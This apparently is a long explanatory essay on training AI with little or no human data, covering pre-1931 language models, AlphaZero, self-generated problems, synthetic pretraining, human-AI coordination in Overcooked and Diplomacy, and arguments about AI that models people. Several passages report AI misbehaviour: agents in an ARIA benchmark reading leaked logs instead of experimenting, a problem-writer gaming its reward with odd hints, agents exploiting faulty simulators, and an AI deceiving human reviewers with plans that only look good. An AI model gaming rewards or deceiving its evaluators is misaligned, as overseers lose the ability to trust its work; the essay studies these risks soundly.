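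Such a test requires training a new model, because telling a modern one to ignore what it learned about later events doesn't work reliably (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). The independent researcher Michael Hla trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a *Nature* feature, describes the results. Hla gave the model observations that had puzzled physicists, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, an idea close to light quanta. But it mostly imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena, and it did not produce relativity or quantum mechanics.

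*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest models of this kind, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. After seeing a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, talkie could solve some programming problems when given 100 attempts at each. Every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting letters, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Performance on this test improves slowly as models of this kind get larger.

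Levine and colleagues also trained an identical model on modern web text. It did better on standard tests, but about half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have understood. They suspect errors in scanned text account for part of the rest.

Later knowledge also gets into the old texts, through misdated documents or modern introductions. Talkie can name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the mid-1930s, and Zhang reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking several of these models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models mostly keep to their cutoff dates, but a low score on later events is weak evidence against a leak if the model can't recall earlier events either.

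These failures are only weak evidence about what the best AI systems could do. Training talkie took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 25,000 times less than the estimate for Grok 4. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT but far less capable than the models of late 2026. Those later models can do original work in at least one field, mathematics. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Zhang, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas that were already in the literature.

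Invented worlds avoid the problem of old books, since no text describes their laws. The British research funding agency ARIA (2026) has built a benchmark in which AI agents must discover the rules of a hidden simulation. Information leaked here too when agents could see logs from earlier attempts, and some tried to read those logs instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment.

Mullainathan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment of this kind, which Zhang also describes. They gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, then looked for the law of gravity it had learned. The model had learned something about the orbits, but it used a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. Old text and scanning errors can't explain that result. Solomonoff's method would have favoured one short law that covers all the systems. This model's training apparently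 didn't favour that law strongly enough, so the model missed the regularity that would have let it learn about a new system from a few numbers.

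## Training without human data

To train a system without human data, a developer has to provide an environment that generates experience. In Mullainathan's experiment, a computer program generated the simulated planets, and it could have generated millions more without any human-written text. A system that only predicts needs nothing else, because the next observation shows whether its prediction was right. A system that learns to act also needs a score that separates good actions from bad ones.

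### AlphaZero

Board games provide both very cheaply, since the rules determine what each move leads to and who has won. At DeepMind, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a system called AlphaZero on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without showing it a single human game. Each game had its own network, which started with random parameters and learned by playing against itself:

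1. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions and that it has rarely tried.
3. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's own, because the search has looked ahead. The program picks its move according to π.
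4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. SGD adjusts the parameters θ to bring v closer to z and p closer to π, and the adjusted network plays the next games.

The error that SGD reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises the estimate. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search gave it 60%, the second term pulls the 10% up towards 60%. The third term is weight decay.

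At first the network's estimates are worthless, but near the end of a game the search reaches actual wins and losses. Once the network recognises positions like those, later searches can predict the result from a few moves earlier, and the estimates gradually improve for positions closer to the opening.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, about 1,400 a second, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips. It also played 24 million games of shogi and 21 million of Go. After four hours of chess training, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program built with extensive human chess knowledge. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also discovered the twelve most popular human openings by itself.

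People still supplied a good deal:

- the complete rules, which the search used to work out positions and results
- a network whose inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board, with extra inputs for things like castling
- the search method and the learning algorithm
- a few settings, such as a maximum length for games and an amount of random exploration that depended on the usual number of legal moves

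AlphaZero needed a huge amount of data, though almost none of it was human-specific. Someone who plays ten games of chess a day for fifty years plays about 180,000 games, and AlphaZero played roughly 240 times as many. This was possible because simulating a game takes very few resources and the simulator is perfect. Self-play also helps in chess because a strong move is strong against any opponent, whereas in cooperative games, agents trained only with copies of themselves can fail with human partners.

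### Searching for environments

Most of the abilities that people want from AI don't come with a ready-made set of rules. In his programme of AI-generating algorithms, Clune wants search to create the environments as well as the architecture and the learning algorithm. The alternative is what he calls the manual path, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then put them together. Clune lists dozens of candidate blocks and doubts that science is organised to combine them, because they interact in unpredictable ways and small teams that publish a few papers a year have little reason to spend a decade on the task.

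Part of Clune's evidence is that learned systems replace hand-designed ones, a pattern Sutton also described. By 2019 the pattern had reached network design, where an automatic search had found the architecture with the best score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. On balance, Clune expected the search path to reach general AI first. He thought environments were the hardest of the three parts and the least studied.

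Progress since then has been uneven. People still design the architectures of the leading models. The best result for learning algorithms is the reinforcement learning rule that Google DeepMind found by search in 2025. In much of the recent work on environments, a language model writes problems or programs for itself or another model. *SPADE* (2026) applies this kind of self-play to synthetic environments made of runnable code.

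### Easy paths and hard paths

Training on chess made AlphaZero superhuman at chess but taught it nothing else. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how common environments are that lead a search to general intelligence. He assumed a training method much like SGD and a network that could be an AGI with the right parameters. The "easy paths" hypothesis is that in many environments, an AGI would score far better than a specialist and small improvements lead towards an AGI. The "hard paths" hypothesis is that such environments are rare. An AGI might have the best possible score in some environment, but SGD would still miss it if every path that reduced the loss ended at a specialist.

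Ngo takes hard paths seriously partly because of AI's record. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and later thought something similar about Go and the computer game StarCraft. Each time, training produced a narrow system. Ngo thinks this happens because a score measures performance on the training tasks, and nobody knows a principled way to reward a model for doing well on very different ones. Humans can do mathematics although they didn't evolve to do it, but it is unclear what would make a network generalise that far.

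Ngo argues that the observer selection effect makes our own evolution weaker evidence that an ordinary environment is enough to produce intelligence like ours. He also lists many unusual conditions that may have helped our ancestors, including large groups, cooked meat, hunting together, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and a flexible voice. He imagines giving another species a brain with as many neurons as ours, without any added weight or energy use, and letting it evolve for a hundred million years in its present body. Nobody can run this experiment, but he guesses that most species would become cleverer at what they already do. He doubts that many would discover scientific laws, because some are too solitary to need language and others have no hands to use tools with.

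Developers can design an environment, which evolution couldn't do, and can give a model language from the start. But Ngo expected some useful conditions to be hard to identify or build. Even the best video games don't let players handle objects as flexibly as people do in reality. Teaching a model to invent scientific theories might take thousands or millions of example theories, and there aren't that many.

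One commenter objected that a lack of environments had never held researchers back. Nobody failed at Go because they lacked a Go simulator, and programs that struggled with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge didn't need more Atari games. GPT-3's developers had more text than they used. Ngo answered that this shows only that researchers hadn't yet mastered their existing environments, and that they might have got closer to AGI with better ones. He asked whether the field would know what to train on if it suddenly had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times the compute. He conceded that his claim was about the coming decades and was much weaker for 2020.

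Another commenter thought that GPT-3's architecture limited it, and that a better algorithm trained on the same text could become an AGI. Ngo expected the ability to reason to come mostly from the training task. Later developments fit Ngo's view somewhat better, because reasoning models kept the transformer and added a new kind of environment, problems with answers that a computer can check. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent also improved when its simulated world contained more varied tasks. But predicting text has taken models much further than Ngo expected, and he agreed in the comments that GPT-3 made the environment look less important than he had thought. Since text is human data, its success as a training environment doesn't show whether there is an easy path without human data.

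### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to give a language model the benefits of self-play. One model both invents programming problems and solves them. Each problem is based on a program, an input and the resulting output, such as a program that reverses a list, the list 1, 2, 3 and the answer 3, 2, 1. When solving, the model sees only part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from several examples and a short description. The computer runs the code to get the right answer, and rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different outputs on two runs.

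The model also gets a reward for inventing useful problems. If the solver succeeds in a fraction r of its attempts at a problem, the reward is 1 − r, or zero if r is 0. A problem that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one that it always gets right earns nothing. This keeps the problems hard but possible as the solver improves, much as AlphaZero always had an opponent of its own strength.

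Zhao and colleagues started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The table gives average scores on human-written coding and mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier model of its size and type by 1.8 points, although the earlier model had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. It still scored lower on mathematics than the best specialist mathematics models. The Llama model did slightly worse than it did when trained on human-selected problems.

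"Zero data" here means no new human data after pretraining. All these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. The process couldn't start with a network with random parameters, because it would almost never write a valid program. The larger Qwen models gained more, while Llama, which started at only 3.4% on mathematics, gained little. We would expect this if self-play mainly develops abilities that models already acquired in pretraining.

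Several successors work outside code, where it is harder to find an outside check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes R-Zero, in which one copy of a model poses problems at the edge of another's ability, and Agent0, which applies the idea to using tools. Another system rewards its problem-writer according to how far the solver's answers agree. A majority vote among the solver's answers is a much weaker check than running a program. If a model makes the same mistake in six answers out of ten, the vote counts the mistake as correct and training reinforces it.

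These systems often stop improving or break down. The survey cites a study that found they normally collapse when developers fail to filter the training data or tie the reward to something real. In one exploratory run of *G-Zero* (2026), a method for open-ended writing, the third round of training collapsed because the model's answers had become so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 answer pairs. The problem-writer had probably learned to raise its reward with odd hints that no longer contained useful guidance. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds back a little human supervision to keep the problems varied and on course. AlphaZero didn't need that supervision because every game could be scored correctly from the rules of chess, however strange the play became.

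### Pretraining on material that nobody wrote

Since the self-play models depend on pretraining, other researchers have tried to replace part of the pretraining text. They first train a network on artificial sequences, a stage called pre-pretraining, and then switch to ordinary text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed, so the network has to keep track of which brackets are still open, as it does with unfinished phrases in a long sentence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) used formal languages and the output of simple algorithms. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported the grid experiment mentioned earlier, in which small random networks set the rules for patterns called cellular automata.

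| Artificial data | Reported saving in later training data |
|---|---|
| Brackets (Hu and colleagues) | 33% |
| Simple algorithms (*Procedural Pretraining*) | 45% for text, 33% for code, 14% for mathematics |
| Cellular automata (Lee and colleagues) | up to 38%, from learning 1.6 times faster |

Even the largest of these savings is less than twofold, but they require very little artificial data. In *Procedural Pretraining*, it made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the total.

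Later tests make the savings look doubtful. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated the bracket experiment in English and five other European languages and found that training on brackets first doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) used cellular automata to reproduce a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. But changing the size of the random numbers with which some of the network's parameters start improved the ordinary model by 9.0% on its own, and the advantage of the automata disappeared.

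Stern and colleagues also found that when total compute was fixed, spending part of it on artificial data never lowered the error on text. This held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, and even with only 100 million tokens of text, where extra passes over the same text worked better than any of the artificial data. Adding artificial data on top of the usual training did help with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the gain was gone by a billion. As with the bent coins, this may be because a useful prior matters most when there is little data. The amounts of text at which artificial data helped are close to what a person hears while growing up.

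Forgetting may be part of the trouble. The models began to lose what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as they switched to ordinary text. Mixing a little artificial data into every batch prevented this, but didn't significantly improve the models' performance on text. The question is still open, because *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested larger models and, as Stern and colleagues describe it, found gains on benchmarks without claiming a lower error on text.

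People chose all these kinds of artificial data, but *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) used a search to choose its data. Two small networks begin with random parameters. One writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. This is similar to Solomonoff's method, which considers every program at once, but it is practical to run.

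The difficulty is deciding which programs to reward. If the program-writer were rewarded for output that is hard to predict, it could print random numbers. Cowsik and colleagues therefore reward programs whose output would push the predictor's parameters in the direction they have moved over the second half of training so far. Random numbers push the parameters in no consistent direction, and output that is already easy to predict hardly moves them.

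The predictor never trained on natural data, but it steadily got better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA. It also learned from examples in its context. Given enough of them, it could reverse strings almost perfectly, and it learned to add, getting the low-order digits right first. By round 512 the program-writer had found a program for the Fibonacci numbers, while 164 million randomly drawn programs included none. The predictor also improved much more slowly when trained on random programs. The search therefore contributed to these gains, though people designed its reward after trying several and used some web text and DNA to choose the training settings.

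Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by extending the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_u is the amount of data about patterns that occur everywhere, such as repetition and nesting, and D_c is the amount of data about particular facts. These patterns and facts are much the same as the laws and arbitrary facts of the previous section. Self-play can increase D_u without limit but adds nothing to D_c, so a network trained only by self-play can never learn what "Tuesday" means.

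They also tested how much ordinary training the self-play replaces. A network that started from self-play finished learning from images after processing 421 million tokens, 28% fewer than the 588 million needed from a random start. For sounds, the totals were 320 million and 496 million, a saving of 35%. These savings are mostly in training time. The image collection held only about 146 million tokens, so the self-play network went through it nearly three times and the other network four times. By the end, the difference in error was small. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and nobody knows whether the method works for much larger ones.

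### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that the next AI systems will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They argue that human data is running out in important fields and that imitating people can't produce discoveries beyond what people know. The agents they describe would learn from one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations, so they could keep adapting for years. They would act through more than text and plan in whatever terms work best, even if people don't think that way. Their rewards would come from measured results, such as the outcome of testing a drug or a material, instead of a person's opinion of whether an action looks good.

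The thesis is weaker than step 5, because "mostly" allows some human data. One of Silver and Sutton's own examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. The rewards Silver and Sutton propose also involve people. For example, an agent meant to improve somebody's health could learn from heart rate and sleep, but that person has to help decide which measurements matter.

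A more serious objection is that few environments are as easy to learn from as chess. AlphaZero saw the results of 1,400 games every second, but an agent that studies fertilisers has to wait months for a harvest. It can plant a thousand plots at once, but it still has to wait for one harvest before it can use the results to plan the next. Simulation would be faster where an accurate simulator exists, but an agent may learn to exploit the mistakes of an inaccurate one. An agent that starts from scratch also learns almost nothing when it fails nearly every time, and pretraining on human text is the best remedy that developers have found so far.

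Both authors have since started companies to pursue the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods that DeepMind used for games. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company agreed to use Google's data centres to build what it calls "superlearners". The company was worth $5 billion by September, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). One of the new cofounders is Junhyuk Oh, the first author of DeepMind's paper on searching for a reinforcement learning rule.

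Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton and his cofounder Khurram Javed reject much of what the experiments above rely on. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the technology investor Sequoia Capital, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. They conclude that an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world for as long as it runs. If they are right, plentiful simulated experience can't teach an agent about most of the world the way it taught AlphaZero chess, and an agent without human data will have to learn from far fewer trials than AlphaZero had.

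## When an AI needs data about people

AlphaZero could learn chess without human games partly because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Much of the work people want from AI is cooperative, and a system that cooperates very well with copies of itself can be nearly useless with a person.

### Competition and cooperation

Let P(x, y) be a player's average winnings with strategy x against an opponent who uses strategy y. A cautious player can pick the strategy with the best worst case, which guarantees winnings of at least

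v = max over x of [ min over y of P(x, y) ]

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this kind, if both sides may choose moves at random, the opponent has a strategy that limits the player's winnings to v. An optimal player therefore gets v against a perfect opponent and at least v against anyone else, including people whose habits it has never seen. If two laboratories train programs that reach different optimal strategies, each program still gets its guaranteed result against the other. Self-play can approach an optimal strategy without human data.

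The guarantee is only a minimum. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random breaks even against anyone, including an opponent who always picks rock, but a player who knew about that habit would win every round. So data about people can be useful in a zero-sum game, though nobody needs it to secure v.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) uses two tiny games to show that an AI that expects perfect play can benefit from a person's mistakes when competing but be hurt by them when cooperating. In the competitive game, the AI picks the branch where a perfect opponent would leave it with 3 points. The person makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players get the same score, and the AI picks the branch that gives 8 points if its partner plays perfectly. The person makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result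 in the game.

### Left or right

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely, and otherwise they crash. An agent with unlimited compute could work out that everyone should keep to the same side, but not which side people use in a particular town, because the two conventions are equally good. The only strategy that is safe whatever the others do is to stay off the road. Self-play doesn't help either, because an agent that practises with copies of itself will settle on one side by accident and has an even chance of picking the wrong one.

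An agent can learn which side of the road people drive on by glancing at the traffic. Suppose it starts out undecided, and one driver in a thousand is on the wrong side at any moment. Seeing one car on the left raises the probability that people drive on the left from 50% to 99.9%. This is the kind of contingent fact that takes the least data to learn, about one bit.

The agent can learn this bit by watching one car only because it already knows that there are two options and that other drivers all follow the same one. Without that knowledge, it might think the driver had simply chosen that side. It also matters that the agent can watch before it drives, since learning the rule by trial would involve a crash.

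### The first Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both get 20 points for each soup they serve. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half the recordings to train a network that imitates human play, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to work well with that network. They also trained two other kinds of agent, one only with copies of itself and the other only with a population of similar agents. A second imitation network, trained on the other half of the recordings, stood in for people in the first round of tests.

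Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves, but did so badly with the stand-in that they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better. Then 60 people each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people work out an agent's peculiarities and adapt to them.

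One of the kitchens is a ring-shaped corridor, so it closely resembles the driving example. For each part of the job, the self-play agents had usually settled on going either clockwise or anticlockwise. When a person came the other way, the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only one of two pots and waited for its soup while their human partner filled the other.

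Carroll and colleagues considered a rival explanation, that the human model helped only because its erratic play forced the agent to cope with a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many different kitchens to see whether self-play would then work better. Much of the later research follows up on this possibility.

### Varied partners instead of human data

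In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the human model with many artificial partners, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each settled on its own conventions, and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of training. The early copies were clumsy and the late ones skilled. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 copies.

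In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with a human model. People also preferred it as a partner. When the researchers left the clumsy partners (the early and middle copies) out of training, the agent's deliveries with a simulated person fell from 10.6 a game to 4.7.

The comparison slightly favored the new method, because the human model came from only half of 25 recorded games, or about 50 minutes of play at the speed of the study. The result still shows that an agent can work with people without having seen any in training. Its training partners disagreed about what to do, so it learned to watch its partner and follow along. This agent is a small example of the inner learner in step 3. It still uses data about people, but collects it during the game.

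An agent can adapt in this way only to the kinds of partners it trained with. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignores what the person is doing and adds onions to the tomatoes, making a soup that doesn't match any order. All its training partners had been trying to score as many points as possible, so none of them had a preference like this.

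*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a kitchen in which the cooks could make either of two soups and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. In tests with 80 human players, the earlier ranking reversed, and the agent trained with a simple human model beat all the standard methods that used only artificial partners. The paper's own method did better still. It trains a network to compress each recorded game into a short code for the partner's style, then generates new partners from new codes. The best version learned mostly from artificial games but concentrated on codes near those of real people, and needed only 20 to 50 human games. It scored 43% more than the strongest standard method in the new kitchen and 60% more in an older one.

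This fits the driving example. There are few ways to divide the work in a simple kitchen, so a large group of random partners will include most of them. A complicated kitchen has far too many for random partners to cover, but a little human data shows which ones matter.

Another approach is to vary the kitchens, as Carroll and colleagues suggested. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that agents trained purely by self-play across many environments can cooperate with people and with unfamiliar agents. An agent that keeps facing new layouts can't rely on a memorised routine. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that varying the environment isn't always enough. In a game where two agents have to meet at either of two places, agents trained this way coped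 with new locations but did much worse with new partners.

Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both partners and kitchens. They also trained the agent to predict what would happen next, which is hard without predicting the partner. Their agent scored highest of the six tested with 73 people, in two kitchens where it had never trained. The study shows that artificial variety can be used better than before. But none of the other five agents had trained on human data, so it doesn't show whether a few human games would have helped more.

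### Coding agents as partners

The best recent results without data from human games come from language models. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) asked models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to write a program that plays a cooperative game well with unknown partners. The models could test each program only against copies of itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. In one kitchen game where partners must agree on a convention as they play, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with themselves and −81 with agents from other runs. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 174 with themselves and 172 with programs from other runs.

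Models trained on an enormous amount of human text aren't evidence for step 5, even if they need no recorded games. Chirra and colleagues checked for memorisation by asking GPT-6 Astra to name the six kitchens, and it got none right. It therefore probably wasn't recalling solutions, but it may still have learned a lot from text about how people share out work. The kitchen tests also paired programs with other programs, and scores with people can be lower. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested a different method with 40 people, found that teams with a person generally scored lower than teams of two AI agents.

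Research on Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, shows that a written description can convey a convention to an AI with little data. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned by self-play to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would guess. Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a written description of the conventions that experienced players use. The resulting programs did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. They did worse when paired with copies of themselves, so the researchers used them to guide self-play. This combination had the best scores both with that bot and with bots trained on more than 147,000 human games.

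### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They also need to cooperate, because a player who gets no help rarely gains much territory. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't ensure a good result when there are more players, because the others can ally against anyone whose play they find useless or threatening.

In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained an agent called DORA to play a version of Diplomacy without conversation, starting from scratch with no human games. It became superhuman in a two-player variant. With the full number of players, its style didn't fit with that of agents that had started from human games. Either style might have worked well among players who shared it, just as driving on either side of the road works if everyone picks the same side.

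The following year, Bakhtin and colleagues anchored self-play to human data. They first trained a network to imitate people, then let the agent look for better moves while penalising it for straying from the imitation. In simplified form, the agent chooses a move a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose the move, Q(a) is its estimated value, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. Suppose people choose one move 80% of the time and another 20%. If the two are equally valuable, the agent keeps the human proportions. If the rarer move is better by λ, the agent plays it about 40% of the time, and if it is better by 5λ, about 97%. Human data therefore decides between equally good options, and the search takes over where one option is clearly better.

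In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of the anchored agent had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games. The human data mainly kept the agent's play compatible with that of the people it played with, and didn't limit the agent to human skill.

### Learning about people on the job

If an agent can pick up a partner's habits during a game, a much stronger learner might pick up human behaviour in general after deployment. A commenter suggested this to Rohin Shah, who had helped design the first Overcooked experiment, in an online discussion of the results. The commenter argued that an agent with a strong enough preference for simple explanations would make only a few more mistakes than the best explanation available to it. This is close to Solomonoff's bound on wrong predictions.

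Shah doubted both that the number would be small and that AI systems would be powerful enough to learn this way. The bound supports the first doubt, because even the shortest program that reproduces human behaviour could be very long. Shah also pointed out that the more kinds of partner an agent has to be ready for, the less well it can coordinate with any of them. For example, two people who win if they both say "heads" or both say "tails" can probably match, but someone with a completely arbitrary partner has no basis for choosing.

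Shah then asked why learning from people after deployment shouldn't count as learning about people. The commenter answered that an agent trained on human behaviour in many settings has to form a broad model of people, which its developers can find and use. An agent that merely adapts doesn't have to separate people from their surroundings. It might treat a person, a phone and a car as one creature that has wireless reception and can travel at 150 kilometres an hour, so nobody should trust its idea of what people value.

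Shah largely accepted this as a description of weaker systems. But he expected that by the time AI could simply adapt to whatever it encountered, it would also have a good concept of "human", because humans are a natural category that any good learner would find. He said he expected people to disagree and didn't defend the claim further.

Shah's position seems reasonable for a learner with varied experience. A person who is tired and hungry in the car is still tired and hungry after getting out and putting down the phone, so a learner that represents people separately from their cars and phones will predict better. A learner that saw only traffic would gain less from this. Zhang and colleagues provide a little evidence for Shah's position, since they could read a partner's skill level from their agent's internal state even though nobody had told the agent that skill existed.

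But the commenter had also said that developers need to be able to find the concept, and Shah's reply doesn't settle that. Training on text makes the concept easier to find, because a language model has connected the word "human" to whatever it knows about humans. A learner trained in a simulated world could have an equally good concept that isn't connected to any word.

### The case for AI that doesn't model people

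*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that ignorance of people, which has so far looked like a defect, could make a very capable system safer. In the paper, a human model is any model of what people want, approve of or do, including one that a system learns from ratings or recorded behaviour.

Their main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and experts examine the plan. If the AI knows nothing about people, a plan that looks good to the experts is probably good, because the AI could not have aimed for their approval. If it has a detailed model of human judgment, it may have found a plan that looks good but isn't. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to a student who practised on past papers. The student's mark partly reflects skill at exams, so it is a less reliable measure of knowledge than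 the mark of someone who studied the subject.

They also worry that a programming mistake could reverse the sign of an AI's objective. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy human preferences might try to frustrate them. An accurate model of people also makes them easier to deceive, and a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

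For these reasons, the route to AI in the five-step argument would be attractive. *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that an AI trained in virtual worlds seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

Kumar and Garrabrant list several difficulties but don't claim that their case is decisive. It is hard to get useful work from a system that doesn't understand what people mean, because explicit descriptions of a task tend to leave out things people care about. Few tasks are free of information about people. A transport network is built for passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. Modelling people may also be the best way to make a system capable.

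In a later conversation with Garrabrant, Shah argued that how much a system models people depends largely on its task, more than on the source of its training feedback. A system needs to know little about people to do physics but a lot to do marketing. Garrabrant replied that safety methods often have people judge a system's reasoning as well as its results, and that these judgments contain a good deal of information about people. Both agreed that this was a real drawback, but Shah was more hopeful that the benefits of human oversight would outweigh it.

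Shah also doubted that developers would take the other route. A system could learn some science without human models, as DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold had. But learning general reasoning without people might require something like evolution. Learning from people seemed so much easier that he expected it to be the best approach in most cases. The progress of language models since then fits that expectation.

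### Knowing what people value and caring about it

An AI's world model may correctly predict what will please people, but the AI's goal determines which of the predicted outcomes it tries to bring about. Similarly, understanding what a victim wants, perhaps better than the victim's friends do, makes a con artist more effective but no kinder.

Suppose a cooking agent is rewarded for each onion soup, and it learns that its partner hates onions. It can then better predict that the partner will walk away from the pot, and it may start fetching the onions itself. More data about the partner's tastes would improve these predictions but wouldn't give the agent any reason to make tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which needs a fixed reward that the researchers know in advance and doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour will match its partners' preferences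 or serve their welfare.

Researchers have proposed making the AI's goal depend on the person. In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI therefore has a reason to find out, and what it learns about the person's wishes changes what it tries to do. Shah considers the full version of such games extremely hard to solve, because the AI has to work out preferences and coordinate at the same time. Strouse and colleagues suggest a more modest remedy: using data on human preferences to adjust and filter trained agents before deployment.

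Both remedies need information from people, which an AI trained on little human data would get late. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value before developers begin to shape its behaviour, so they can build on concepts it already has. That doesn't ensure that it will adopt those values. But a system trained in worlds without people might acquire its goals first and learn what people value only after deployment, when it would use that knowledge to pursue the goals it already had.

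## Whether data-hungry AI can design a learner that needs little data

An AI trained on vast amounts of human text might design a learner that needs little data. Patel describes this as the leading companies' plan for jobs they can't prepare a model for in advance. First, SGD and a vast amount of human data produce a system that can do AI research. Then that system finds a learning algorithm about as sample-efficient as a person's, and the new algorithm learns everything else.

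This two-stage route changes step 2 of the argument. The search for the learner is no longer blind, because the AI searching for it was trained on most of what people have written about machine learning. Step 5 would then be true only of the second system, and the route as a whole would use more human data than any learner in history.

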